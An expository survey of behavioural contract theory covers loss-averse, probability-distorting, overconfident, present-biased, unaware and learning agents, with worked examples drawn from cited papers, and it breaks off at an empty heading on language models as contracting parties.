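**Ordinary risk aversion.** Real agents may also be risk-averse in the classical sense, which favors finer differences in pay. In the web appendix to *Binary Payment Schemes* (2010), Herweg and colleagues prove that a bonus contract remains optimal if this risk aversion is slight. For stronger risk aversion, they rely on numerical examples with three performance levels. When two of the three levels indicated effort and λ was 1.1 (with η = 1), the best contract had two wages only at the lowest degree of risk aversion they tried. When λ was 1.3 or 1.5, it had two wages at every degree they tried. These examples cannot show whether two wages would still be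 optimal if performance were measured on many levels.

**Strong loss aversion.** If k is above 1, the agent sometimes refuses a free chance to win a prize. With k = 2, he would refuse a free lottery ticket whenever his chance of winning was below one half, because the disappointment he expects from not winning would outweigh the value he expects from the prize. The bonus theorem excludes such agents, and the worked example, with k = 1, is exactly at the limit. If k is raised to 1.5 or more in that example, no bonus for high output alone can induce high effort, however large.

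**Continuous effort.** Strong loss aversion is a bigger problem when the agent can choose any level of effort. Disappointment is most likely when the chance of a bonus is one half, so he may prefer doing nothing or working as hard as he can to anything in between. If there are only two performance levels, an idle agent still has a 10 per cent chance of the bonus, and η = 1, Herweg and colleagues' condition implies that no bonus can induce moderate effort once λ exceeds 2.25.

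Their remedy is for the principal to pay the bonus some of the time even after a bad result. In their model with continuous effort, this lowers her cost if and only if k is above 1. With only two effort levels, it can lower her cost at a smaller k. In Kőszegi's example with k = 1, she could pay a bonus of 4 after medium or high output and toss a coin to decide whether to pay it after low output. An agent who works hard is then much less likely to be disappointed, and the premium falls from 0.67 to 0.56. The principal gains by adding noise to her own evidence, which departs even further from the classical theory than ignoring a signal does.

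The principal must commit to the coin toss in advance, since she would prefer not to pay after a bad result. Daido and Murooka, whose work Kőszegi surveys, suggest team pay as a credible substitute. Under team pay, an agent who fails is still paid something if a colleague succeeds.

**When expectations form.** The worked example assumes that the agent's expectations adjust to the effort he chooses, so if he slacks he also stops hoping for the bonus. This suits jobs in which pay arrives long after the work. If he forms his expectations before choosing his effort, slacking exposes him to the disappointment of missing a bonus he had counted on. Suppose η = 1, λ = 2 and he also feels gains and losses in effort. If he expects to work hard, a bonus of 2.25 for medium output or better is enough to keep him working hard, at a premium of 0.50. A bonus for high output only must be 2.57, at a premium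 of 0.57. The two-wage contract with the lower threshold is still cheaper, but by 0.07 instead of 1.33.

The agent's expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If he expected to slack, he slacks even with the same bonus of 2.25. Herweg and colleagues show that the two-wage result holds if he settles on the highest effort consistent with his expectations. If he instead settles on the consistent plan he likes best, the optimal contract may have more than two wages.

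Agents might compare their pay with a reference point other than the full range of wages they expect. De Meza and Webb's *Incentive Design under Loss Aversion* (2007) found that the best contract in such cases has stretches of flat pay and often rewards success without punishing failure. When the reference point is the median wage, pay is flat up to the median performance and rises with results above it, so the informativeness principle fails only for the lower half of results.

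Herweg and colleagues object to using the median wage as the reference point because a small change in the odds can make it jump. If a manager earns $1 million with probability 0.51 and $2 million otherwise, the median is $1 million and he never feels a loss. A small shift in the odds moves the median to $2 million, and he feels a loss almost half the time. Their own reference point changes smoothly with the odds. But their agent treats a bonus and a penalty that produce the same wages as the same contract, so the model cannot explain why framing pay as a loss would matter. Workplace experiments have tested whether it does.

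**Longer relationships.** The two-wage contract comes from a single-period model. Macera's *Intertemporal incentives under loss aversion* studies an agent who reacts today to news about both present and future pay. Under mild conditions, the principal pays a fixed wage now and puts all the uncertainty into later payments.

### Agents who overrate small chances

Besides being loss averse, many people depart from the classical model by acting as if small probabilities were larger than they are, and medium and large ones smaller. Economists describe this with a weighting function w(p), which replaces the true probability p of getting at least a certain amount. A common form, due to Drazen Prelec, is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a). When a is between 0 and 1, it overweights probabilities below about 0.37 and underweights those above.

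When there are only two wages, expectation-based loss aversion is also equivalent to weighting probabilities. The agent values a bonus D, paid with probability P, at PD − kP(1 − P)D, which is P²D when k = 1. The two kinds of agent therefore differ most in how they value rare prizes.

| True chance of a bonus | Weight with Prelec's function, a = 0.65 | Weight with loss aversion, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
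| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Suppose the agent in the running example weights probabilities according to the middle column and is not loss averse. Hard work raises his chance of the top outcome from 1/2 to 5/6, or by 0.33, but he perceives an increase of only 0.26. He therefore chooses ordinary effort under the contract (0, 0, 3), and the principal gets 2.5. Raising the top payment to 3.79 would induce him to work hard but leave her only 2.84, so she does better with a contract for ordinary effort, which earns her 3.

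She can do even better with a lottery. If she pays for the top outcome only one time in ten, the payment must be about 29.3 to induce hard work. This costs her 2.44 on average, so she keeps 3.56, slightly more than she could get from a rational agent. An agent with loss aversion of k = 1 would need a prize of 288 in the same lottery to prefer hard work to doing nothing, which would cost her 24 on average, four times the value of the work.

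*Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities* (González-Jiménez, 2024) develops this idea into a general contract. The principal multiplies an ordinary payment scheme by 1/r and pays it with probability r, and otherwise pays nothing, so the average cost is unchanged. If the agent's utility from money is linear, the lottery motivates him more whenever w(r) is greater than r. If his utility is the square root of the payment, he must treat a 10 per cent chance as more than 32 per cent, and Prelec's function with a = 0.65 gives a much lower weight. These conditions are exact when output depends only on effort. When luck also affects output, the model's assumptions require weighting the combined probability of the lottery and the output, but the proof weights the two probabilities separately and multiplies the results, which generally gives a different answer.

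González-Jiménez tested the contract on 172 students at Tilburg University, who added up two-digit numbers for ten rounds of four minutes. Some earned a fixed rate for each correct sum. Others earned a higher rate with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 and otherwise nothing for their sums, at the same average cost. The students with a 10 per cent chance outperformed those on the fixed rate, and the other two lotteries made no difference. The students' choices between gambles revealed roughly linear utility and strong overweighting of small chances. This overweighting accounted for the extra output and came mainly from difficulty in telling probabilities apart rather than from optimism. The session lasted about 80 minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether workers would stay motivated after losing the draw month after month.

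Firms rarely pay wages by lottery, but a bonus for a very high sales target works similarly because few employees expect to reach it. González-Jiménez (2022), in *Optimal Incentives without Expected Utility*, found that the type and degree of an agent's probability distortion determine whether incentives work at all and at which output levels pay should rise. Depending on the agent, the best contract may be a salary, a lump-sum bonus or a commission on high performance.

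Stock options are another form of long shot. An option gives an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that level. An option that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise costs the firm 1 on average. An employee with Prelec's weights would give up 1.79 in salary for it, whereas a classical risk-averse employee would give up less than 1.

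*Probability weighting and employee stock options* (Spalt, 2013) uses probability weighting to explain why firms with more volatile shares grant more options to employees below executive level. Standard models predict that risk-averse employees would find options on volatile shares less attractive. Spalt's model, with weighting parameters taken from laboratory experiments, fits the data on option grants well.

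González-Jiménez points out that Spalt's model leaves out the incentive constraint, so it explains why a firm would pay employees in options they overvalue, but not whether the options make them work harder. An ordinary employee of a large firm has almost no influence on the share price, so even if he greatly overweights the chance of a large gain, he has little reason to change his effort.

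## Models of agents with mistaken beliefs

Agents with mistaken beliefs have the odds wrong, whereas an employee who overvalues stock options may know the odds and still act as if they were better. If an agent misjudges what he will earn from the action he takes, he may accept a contract that is worth less to him than his alternatives. If he misjudges only what he would earn from other actions, he accepts the contract for sound reasons, but the bonus needed to keep him at his task may be larger or smaller than for an agent with correct beliefs.

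### A wrong model fitted to true data

An experienced worker tends to be right about the results of the action he takes and wrong about those of other actions, because he sees only the results of what he does. Schumacher and Thysen (2022) build a theory on this in *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, where the agent fits a simplified model of cause and effect to accurate data.

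Their main example is a marketer who makes cold calls. The calls inform customers but damage the firm's reputation, which he has never considered. Suppose that calls raise the chance that customers are well informed from 20 to 80 percent, and lower the chance that the firm's reputation is good from 90 to 50 percent. The chance of high sales is 10 percent, plus 50 percentage points if customers are well informed and 30 if the reputation is good. It is therefore 65 percent with calls and 47 percent without. The marketer always makes the calls.

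1. Calls raise the chance that customers are well informed from 20 to 80 percent, which is true.
2. In his records, sales are high 75 percent of the time when customers are well informed and 25 percent of the time when they are not. Both figures are correct for a firm that makes cold calls.
3. With calls, he expects high sales with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65, which is exactly right.
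4. Without calls, he expects 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. The truth is 0.47, because the firm's reputation would recover.

Suppose a marketer who misunderstands the role of reputation thinks his calls raise the probability of high sales by 30 percentage points, when they raise it by 18. If calling costs him 0.9 in effort and he has limited liability, a bonus of 3 for high sales is enough to keep him calling, whereas a marketer who understood reputation would need 5. High sales occur with probability 0.65 when he calls, so the principal's expected cost is 1.95 instead of 3.25.

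The contract does not exploit him in Schumacher and Thysen's sense, because his true payoff is at least what he could get elsewhere. He expects to net 1.05 and does. But he would net 1.41 under the same contract if he stopped calling, and he cannot learn this from his records.

The effect of the mistake depends on how much the principal values high sales. If they are worth 20 to her, she wants the calls either way, and his mistake moves 1.30 from him to her. If they are worth 12, a bonus of 5 would cost her more than the calls bring in, so she would pay nothing to a marketer who understood reputation and go without the calls. The mistake then makes her better off by 0.21 and him by 1.05. Schumacher and Thysen assume a risk-averse agent without limited liability, who ends up with the value of his outside option in any case. In their model, the smaller bonus exposes him to less risk, and the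 principal keeps the saving. If he overlooked a good effect of his work instead of a bad one, she would have to pay him more.

The forecast in step 3 is correct only if the agent accounts for any link between two things that, in his picture, jointly affect a third. Suppose a project succeeds only if two conditions hold, each holds half the time, and they almost always hold together. An agent who treats them as unrelated expects success a quarter of the time instead of about half. His forecast for his usual action can then be wrong too, which can leave him open to exploitation.

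An agent can also ignore a great deal without making mistakes. If a marketer only advertises and other employees make the cold calls, he can leave the calls out of his model and still correctly predict the results of anything he might do. If he is promoted to run the department, his effort also sets the callers to work, and he overestimates its effect. Adding the callers to his model does not help as long as he overlooks the damage they do to the firm's reputation.

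### Which signals the contract should use

Schumacher and Thysen restate the informativeness principle for this agent. If he correctly foresees how often each result and each signal occur together, the best contract uses a signal only if, according to his own model, it gives information about his action that the result does not. As in the classical version, an irrelevant signal would only make his pay riskier, but here relevance depends on the agent's model. If he misjudged how often the signal and the result coincide, the principal might use an irrelevant signal anyway, as a bet against him.

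Suppose that the principal can also measure how well informed customers are. The marketer thinks that sales are only a noisy sign of this, so she pays him for informed customers alone. A bonus of 1.5 is enough and costs her 1.2 on average. For a marketer who understood reputation, the best evidence of cold calls would be well-informed customers combined with poor sales. A bonus for that combination would cost her only 1.03 on average, so his mistake costs her 0.17.

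Schumacher and Thysen use the same reasoning to explain why many executives earn more when the whole economy does well. In the classical theory, the optimal contract adjusts their pay for their rivals' results. An executive who credits his firm's results to himself, and overlooks the economy's effect on all firms, sees the comparison with rivals as noise and would want compensation for it. The better-known explanation is that executives influence the boards that set their pay, but Schumacher and Thysen object that this does not explain why the pay carries needless risk. Their own explanation requires senior managers to overlook something as visible as the state of the economy.

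The terms of the contract need not make the agent suspicious either. He is right about the results of his usual action, so the payments look to him like the cheapest way to get him to take it. They would not look that way if he simply overrated his chance of success. Even if his cost of effort were close to zero, the principal would offer a sizable bonus to profit from his optimism, and he might wonder why she did not offer something close to a flat wage.

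### A principal who bets against the agent's beliefs

An agent without relevant experience can be wrong about the effects of every action, including the one he takes. Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) simulate such agents in *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*. Each simulated job has five possible states, three actions and three steps. At each step the principal offers payments that depend on which state comes next, and the agent chooses an action. The principal knows the true probability of each next state, but the agent acts on his own beliefs about these probabilities, which are drawn at random and which he never revises. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, payments lie between 0 and 2, and the results are averages over 20 trials.

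When the principal knows the probabilities the agent assigns to events, she promises more in total than she would to an agent who shared her beliefs, but she pays less on average and is better off. The agent expects more than he receives on average. The principal minimizes her true expected payment, subject to what the agent thinks he will earn, so she favors payments for events he thinks are more likely than they are. If he thinks an event has a probability of 1/2 and the true probability is 1/4, a promise of 4 is worth 2 to him and costs her 1 on average. The larger total matters less than it seems to, because it adds up payments for events that cannot all happen.

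In a second set of simulations, the principal infers the agent's beliefs about the odds from his choices, starting with a list of 300 candidate models. In each of 200 episodes, she draws a candidate according to her current beliefs, offers the contract that would be best for it, and updates her beliefs after seeing what the agent did. With three steps per episode, she settled on the right model. With one step, she sometimes did not, because the agent rarely or never tried some actions. When the right model was missing from the list, she continued to consider several candidates. Small errors in her estimate could greatly reduce her payoff, while larger ones could be harmless. Her task is easier than it would be under hidden action because she sees the agent's actions.

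The principal's gain depends on the agent never noticing that his pay falls short and on her own odds being correct. Such a contract is a bet between two people who disagree, and she loses it if she is the one who is mistaken.

### Agents who overrate themselves

People often misjudge their own abilities. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites physicians who diagnosed pneumonia with 88 percent confidence and were right 20 percent of the time. Chief financial officers of top American companies gave ranges that they thought were 80 percent likely to contain the stock market's return, but only 33 percent of the ranges did.

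Economists distinguish two forms of overconfidence. An agent with baseline optimism overrates his chance of success at a given level of effort, and an agent with control optimism overrates how much effort raises that chance. Suppose the agent in the running example thinks that hard work brings the top outcome nine times in ten, when the true rate is five in six. A top payment of 2.5 is then enough to make him work hard, and the principal keeps 3.92 instead of 3.5. The agent nets 0.08, but would have netted 0.25 from ordinary effort under the same contract.

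An agent who overestimates his chance of success by the same amount for both kinds of effort still needs a top payment of 3, because the difference between the two chances stays the same. Limited liability protects him here, since the principal could profit from his optimism only by taking money from him after a bad result.

*Overconfidence and moral hazard* (de la Rosa, 2011) finds that, without limited liability, an agent's overconfidence has conflicting effects on the optimal bonus. The agent overvalues pay for success, which favors a large bonus, but he also overestimates how much his effort affects the outcome, so a small bonus is enough to make him work. The second effect dominates if he is moderately overconfident.

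Kőszegi gives a simple version in which high effort succeeds with probability q and low effort never does. The agent thinks the probability is q̃, and values his pay at its average minus its variance, both by his own odds. If the principal only wanted to bet against him, she would set the gap between the two wages at

(q̃ − q) / (2q̃(1 − q̃)).

The principal uses this pay gap unless the agent needs a wider one to work hard. The table gives the results when the true probability is 0.5, high effort costs the agent 0.2 and his outside option is worth 0. His true payoff is calculated with the true probability.

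| Agent's estimate | Gap between wages | Average wage | True payoff with one principal | Gain from his mistake if principals compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.06 | −0.36 | −0.14 |

At an estimate of 0.6, the agent needs a smaller bonus and so bears less risk, which raises the total surplus by 0.04. A lone principal takes all of that gain and a little more from the agent. If several principals compete for him, he receives the whole surplus, so his mistake makes him better off. Above an estimate of about 0.66, the bet determines the size of the bonus, which soon grows so large that the added risk reduces the surplus. At 0.8, the agent is worse off whether he faces one principal or several.

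Luís Santos-Pinto, in work that Kőszegi surveys, asked when the principal gains from an overconfident agent. If she can see his effort, she always gains. If she cannot, she gains if he is control optimistic and some technical conditions hold. A control pessimist, like the agent who thought hard work succeeds only four times in five, costs her money.

These results assume that the principal knows what the agent believes. *Optimism, overconfidence, and moral hazard* defines both traits by the contracts an agent prefers, so in principle she could infer them from his choices. When she cannot tell agents apart, small bets may not be worth making. Kőszegi describes an example from Eliaz and Spiegler in which a law school's students overestimate their chance of ending up in the nonprofit sector. The school can offer a loan that is slightly cheaper for students who do and much more expensive for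 those who go into corporate law.

Suppose a student's true chance of entering one of two careers is 0.5, but some students think it is 0.55 and others 0.8. The school gains 5 cents from a mildly optimistic student for each dollar by which repayments differ between the careers. A very optimistic student values the same loan 25 cents more per dollar of difference, and the school has to leave him that much so that he doesn't choose it over the loan meant for him. Unless mild optimists are far more numerous, the school does better to offer them a loan with the same repayment in either career and vary repayments only for the others. A contract that exploits optimism should therefore do so on a large scale.

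Mistaken beliefs can also raise costs for people who make no mistake. Sandroni and Squintani, whose work Kőszegi also surveys, studied insurance customers who wrongly believe they are low risks. These customers choose the same policies as people who really are low risks, so the price of those policies rises for everyone who buys them.

### Agents who misjudge their future behavior

Many people plan to do unpleasant things soon and then put them off. Economists describe this with β-δ discounting, under which a person at time *t* values a stream of benefits and costs u at

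uₜ + βδuₜ₊₁ + βδ²uₜ₊₂ + …

Here δ is the ordinary discount for each period of delay (unrelated to the margin of error in earlier models), and β below 1 is an extra discount on everything in the future. With β = 1/2 and δ = 1, a person would rather pay 150 next month than 100 today, but would not make that trade between two future months, so his plans change when the time comes.

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin added a second parameter, β̂, for what the person believes his future β will be. A person who foresees his present bias has β̂ = β. A fully naive person has β̂ = 1 and expects to stick to his plans. Partly naive people have a β̂ between β and 1.

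When hidden action is the only problem, it may not matter whether the agent foresees his present bias. If the agent in the running example works now, is paid later and has β = 0.9, the principal must raise the top payment from 3 to 3.33, which leaves her 3.22. She must pay this much whether or not he foresees his bias, because the payment has to motivate him when he chooses his effort, and he would accept the contract in either case.

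Foresight matters when the agent signs a contract that will govern his later choices. DellaVigna and Malmendier studied firms that sell things like gym membership, which require effort now and bring benefits later. If a visit brings a benefit of 10 and β is 1/2, the benefit feels like 5 when the time comes to go. The best contract for a member who foresees this takes 5 off the price of each visit and recovers the money through the membership fee. He then goes exactly when the benefit exceeds the effort, and neither side loses.

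Naive customers fare worse. In an example that draws on his work with Paul Heidhues and on Eliaz and Spiegler's, Kőszegi considers competing lenders who have funds at no interest and a borrower with β = 1/2. If the borrower foresees his bias, he borrows the right amount and repays it. If he does not, the lenders offer him a loan of 100 that he can settle by repaying either 50 next month or 100 the month after.

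1. When he signs, he plans to repay 50 next month, so the loan seems to cost half of what he borrows.
2. Next month, 100 a month later feels like 50. The two options are now equally good, and he puts off paying.
3. He repays 100, and the lender breaks even.

The naive borrower's mistake makes him borrow too much. Suppose a loan of *c* is worth 20√*c* to a borrower. One who expects to repay in full borrows 100, which is worth 200 to him, and gains 100. The naive borrower borrows 400, which is worth 400 to him. He expects to repay only 200 and gain 200, but he repays 400 and gains nothing. The lenders make no profit in either case, so his mistake destroys the whole surplus of 100.

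A tiny misjudgment has the same effect. A borrower who thinks his β will be 0.51 expects to pay early, since 50 is less than 51, and delays when β turns out to be 0.50. Slight overconfidence changes a contract only slightly, but here the lender has placed the borrower exactly at the point of indifference, much as the optimal contract (0, 0, 3) does with the agent in the running example. This requires the lender to know β exactly and the borrower to be sure of his wrong estimate. In another model by Eliaz and Spiegler, the agent thinks only that his preferences may stay the same. If he is nearly right about the odds, he gets the contract that is best for him. Only a sufficiently naive agent gets one that rewards him for keeping to his plan and penalizes him for abandoning it.

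A cap on penalties would prevent most of the harm. If delay may add no more than 10 to what the borrower owes, the lender can ask for 90 next month or 100 the month after. The borrower still wrongly expects to pay early. But each extra dollar he borrows now adds a full dollar to the repayment he expects, so he borrows 100 and gains 100.

Lenders also face different kinds of borrowers. In *Behavioural Biases and Contract Theory*, Foschi (2016) finds that a principal who can infer something about agents' true preferences from their beliefs must choose between exploiting the most naive agents and offering an efficient contract to the most common type.

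### Clauses the agent has not thought of

The naive borrower has read the whole contract and misjudges only himself. Other agents overlook a clause or an option, and workplace experiments have measured a similar lack of understanding among employees. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, some customers ignore the price of an add-on that they will later need. Suppose that a product costs 100 to make, the add-on costs nothing to make and sells for 20, and half the customers ignore the add-on's price. Competition pushes the price of the product down to 90. Careful customers find a substitute for the add-on and pay 90, while the others pay 110 and so subsidize them. Any effort that careful customers put into the substitute reduces total surplus, because the add-on costs nothing to make.

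An honest rival who charged 100 for everything could not win by explaining the trick, because customers who learned of it would buy the cheap product and avoid the add-on. Insurance may work differently. In Filiz Ozbay's *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory*, a lone insurer may deliberately leave out events that the customer has not foreseen, but competition among equally well-informed insurers promotes awareness. The difference may be partly because customers who learn of a new danger want more insurance, whereas those who learn of a hidden fee become less profitable.

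An agent may also be unaware of actions he could take. Suppose the agent in the running example has never thought of ordinary effort and assumes that hard work is the only way to do the job. The principal then needs only to cover his cost, so she takes the whole surplus and he loses the 0.5 he would otherwise have earned. Von Thadden and Zhao study this kind of contract, in which the principal can either leave the agent unaware or inform him. In *Equilibrium Contracts and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2017), an early version of their theory, Schumacher and Thysen let the principal choose which variables the agent knows about. This single framework covers unawareness, hidden fees and overconfidence.

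A sensible agent might protect himself by asking why the principal would make such an offer. Chen and Zhao (2013), in *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, call a contract justifiable if it is the best one for the principal given everything the agent knows about. An agent who accepts only justifiable contracts cannot fall for an offer that is too good to be true, but he will also refuse offers that are generous by mistake. Chen and Zhao therefore let him assign a probability ρ to the offer being a trap and, if he wishes, spend effort looking for one.

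Suppose a suspiciously good contract is worth 10 to the agent if it is a mistake and −20 if it is a trap, which he believes has probability ρ. If he cannot check, he expects 10 − 30ρ from signing and signs if ρ is below 1/3. Now suppose he can pay 1 for a check that uncovers a trap half the time. If he checks and refuses any trap he finds, he expects 9 − 20ρ. He therefore signs without checking if ρ is below 0.1, checks first if it is between 0.1 and 0.45, and refuses if it is higher. A trap is thus most likely to succeed when traps are so rare that agents do not check for them.

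*Strategic Mis-Selling and Pre-Contractual Cognition* (Zhao 2009) models a seller who knows whether a standard product suits the buyer, and a buyer who can spend effort finding out before signing. In a single transaction, there is no equilibrium in which the seller always tells the truth. If buyers could count on honesty, they would have no reason to check, and the seller could then profit from lying.

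## Simulated, learning and AI agents

An agent can respond to a contract without beliefs about the odds. He can try different actions, remember what each one paid and move toward those that paid well. Computer scientists judge such a learner by his regret, the difference between what he could have earned and what he did earn.

Suppose the job in the running example lasts 300 rounds. For the first 200, the principal pays slightly more than 3 for the top outcome and nothing for the others. For the last 100, she pays nothing. The table gives the total that each action would have earned the agent if he had taken it in every round so far.

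| After round | Doing nothing | Ordinary effort | Hard work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 250 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 300 | 0 | 0 | −100 |

A mean-based learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned him and almost never takes an action whose total is well below the best. Several standard learning algorithms work this way. In this example, the agent works hard for 200 rounds because hard work has a very slightly higher total. Once the pay stops, the total for hard work falls by 2 a round and the total for ordinary effort by 1. Ordinary effort then has the highest total, so he continues with it, unpaid, until the job ends.

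The agent's regret is the most he could have earned by taking a single action in every round, minus what he did earn. He made 100 in the paid rounds and lost 100 in the unpaid ones, so he earned 0 in total. No single action would have earned him more than 0, so he has no regret. Swap regret, a stricter measure, is the most he could have gained by replacing one action with another wherever he took it. Doing nothing whenever he made an ordinary effort would have saved him 100, so his swap regret is 100, or a third of a unit per round. An agent whose average swap regret tends to zero would have stopped working soon after the pay stopped.

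### Paying first, then nothing

The principal earns 3.5 in each paid round and 4 in each unpaid one, an average of 3.67. She would have earned 3.5 per round by always offering the optimal contract.

Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, studied a principal who may only scale one contract up or down over time, as she does when she varies a percentage. They proved that her best plan against a mean-based learner is to offer a fixed contract for part of the job and nothing afterwards. The learner responds to his average pay to date, so early payments raise that average for more rounds than late ones do. If she can also change the relative size of the payments, she can sometimes do better, and Guruganesh and colleagues leave the best plan for that case open.

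In the running example the principal gains, but the agent's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0 and the total surplus falls from 4 to 3.67. In other cases both sides gain. Take the agent from an earlier example who can produce 1 for free, 10 at a cost of 8.1 or 100 at a cost of 97.2, and suppose the free output is worth slightly more than 1. The best fixed percentage is then zero, which leaves the principal with about 1 and the agent with nothing. If she instead pays 99 percent for ten elevenths of the rounds and then stops paying, he produces 100 while she pays and 10 afterwards. She averages about 1.8 a round and he averages about 0.9. An agent who avoided swap regret would have earned less here. No changing contract beats the best fixed one against such an agent, so she would have paid nothing.

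The principal's gain depends on knowing when the job will end. If she stops paying after round 200 and the job ends there, she averages only her usual 3.5. If it runs to round 400, the agent is idle for the last 100 rounds and her average drops to 2.75. Guruganesh and colleagues show that as the range of possible end dates widens, the advantage she can guarantee over the best fixed contract shrinks toward zero.

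The gain also depends on the agent weighing old pay as heavily as recent pay. Few people would keep working without pay for a third of their time on the job. The model is more plausible where rewards are vague and shifting, such as when a new employee gradually learns what colleagues consider good work, or where software makes the choices.

### What a learner costs the principal

For most learners the difference from classical theory shrinks over time, and Lin and Chen (2025) worked out how fast in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*. They drop the assumption that the principal commits to her contract, so the agent has to choose before he knows the terms. They show that, for the principal's purposes, a learner with average regret δ is equivalent to an agent whose responses fall short of optimal by δ on average. If U is her payoff from the optimal contract with a rational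 agent, she can guarantee about U minus a multiple of √δ. If the learner's average swap regret is δ, she cannot get more than U plus a multiple of δ.

The principal can lose more with a learner because his shortfall is limited only on average. In the running example, an agent who must always stay within 0.01 of his best payoff can lower the principal's payoff by only 0.025, since a top payment of 3.03 rules out ordinary effort. A learner can fall short by more than 0.01 in some rounds if he makes up for it in others. With a top payment of 3.19, ordinary effort is about 0.063 worse for him than hard work, so an average shortfall of 0.01 allows him to choose it in 16 percent of rounds. The principal's payoff then averages about 3.19, and no other top payment guarantees her more. She loses about 0.31, twelve times as much as with the first agent.

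Mistakes in the principal's favor are worth much less. If she lowers the top payment to 2.97, an agent who still works hard earns 0.01 less per round than he could, and she keeps 3.525. If she lowers it to 2.90, hard work earns him 0.033 less per round than ordinary effort, so with the same average loss he can work hard in only 30 percent of rounds. He makes an ordinary effort in the rest, and her average drops to 2.86.

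The average regret of standard algorithms falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the principal's worst-case loss falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root. Halving that loss takes 16 times as many rounds.

The upper limit does not hold for mean-based learners, as the 300-round job showed. It can also fail when the agent has private information, as bidders in auctions do, even if he avoids swap regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) surveys this work and notes that a principal who foresees how an agent learns can often beat the classical payoff by a constant amount per round, but that this exploitation is not inevitable.

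### Regret in place of shared beliefs

Classical theory also assumes that both sides hold the same beliefs about the odds, called a common prior. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, replace this assumption with a limit on the agent's regret. In their example, a drug company (the principal) designs trials and a regulator (the agent) approves or rejects each drug. The company wants approval whatever the drug's quality, and the regulator wants to make the correct decision.

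If the company and the regulator both know that a third of drugs are good, the company's best trial recommends every good drug and half of the bad ones. A recommended drug is then good with probability one half, which is just enough for the regulator to approve it, so two thirds of all drugs are approved. Like the contract (0, 0, 3), this trial leaves the agent (here the regulator) indifferent, so a small disagreement about the odds could make it fail.

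Camara and colleagues do not assume fixed odds that a drug is good. Each drug's quality becomes public afterwards, and the company uses this record to forecast the next one. It then picks the trial that works best against a regulator whose choices may fall short of optimal by up to ε. Recommending only 45 percent of bad drugs, for instance, raises the chance that a recommended drug is good to 53 percent but lowers approvals to 63 percent. The company's loss is roughly ε, plus the regulator's average regret divided by ε, plus forecasting errors that shrink over time. The best ε is therefore about the square root of the regulator's average regret. The profit-sharing repair for small mistakes involves the same trade-off.

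Low ordinary regret is too weak a condition, because a regulator with inside knowledge of the drugs can easily beat an uninformed benchmark and still behave erratically. Camara and colleagues therefore hold the agent to a standard that reflects whatever information his behavior would reveal under other policies. If he knows more than the principal, her guarantee includes a further loss that does not shrink to zero over time.

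### When the principal has to learn

A principal who does not know the agent's costs or odds can also learn by trial and error, offering contracts and watching the outcomes. But a tiny change in a contract can change what the agent does. In the running example, giving the agent a share of 0.50 is one of the best percentage contracts and earns the principal 3. A share of 0.51 earns her 2.94, while a share of 0.49 leads the agent to switch to ordinary effort and earns her 2.04. Dütting and colleagues point out that with percentage contracts she can always err safely on the high side, because slightly exceeding the best share reduces her earnings only slightly.

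With other contracts, the principal may not know which payments she can safely change. Adding 0.05 to the top payment of (0, 0, 3) costs her 0.04 and makes the agent more willing to work hard. Adding it to the middle payment instead makes the agent stop working hard. Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* that moving the payments toward the principal's own rewards is always fairly safe, but that only a narrow cone of contracts around that direction shares this property. To be sure of finding a nearly optimal contract, she has to test a number of cones that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

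In September 2026, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong showed in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* that, with *m* outcomes, the total shortfall over T rounds grows as T raised to the power *m*/(*m* + 1), apart from logarithmic factors. They also found a gap in the earlier argument that learning must be slow with many outcomes, and supplied a new proof.

| Contracts the principal considers | Total shortfall after T rounds | Extra rounds needed to halve the average shortfall |
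|---|---|---|
| Percentages, any number of outcomes | T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |
| Any contract, 3 outcomes | T^(3/4) | 16 times as many |
| Any contract, 10 outcomes | T^(10/11) | 2,048 times as many |

Ai and colleagues show that each additional category of performance makes a good contract slower to find, which the informativeness principle does not account for. A principal who offers only percentage contracts learns quickly, but the contract she finds may be worth less. In the running example, she would settle on a contract worth about 3 and never find the one worth 3.5.

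These are worst cases, and the hard examples involve a great many actions. Poiani and Bernasconi (2026), in *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, study an agent with two actions and a fixed cost of effort that the principal does not know. The principal searches for the cost by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, then commits to a nearly optimal contract with a safety margin. Her total shortfall grows only as the square root of T. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (2026) shows that the amount of data a principal needs to find a good percentage does not grow with the number of actions.

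Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, simulate a principal and an agent who learn at the same time. The principal pays a percentage for work that the agent hands to a large language model, and the agent secretly chooses which model to use and how much computation to buy. The costs and success rates come from pairs of real models on two standard sets of test questions. Both parties start out ignorant and use simple trial-and-error algorithms, and they end up close to the contract and the response that the theory predicts.

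### Language models as the contracting parties

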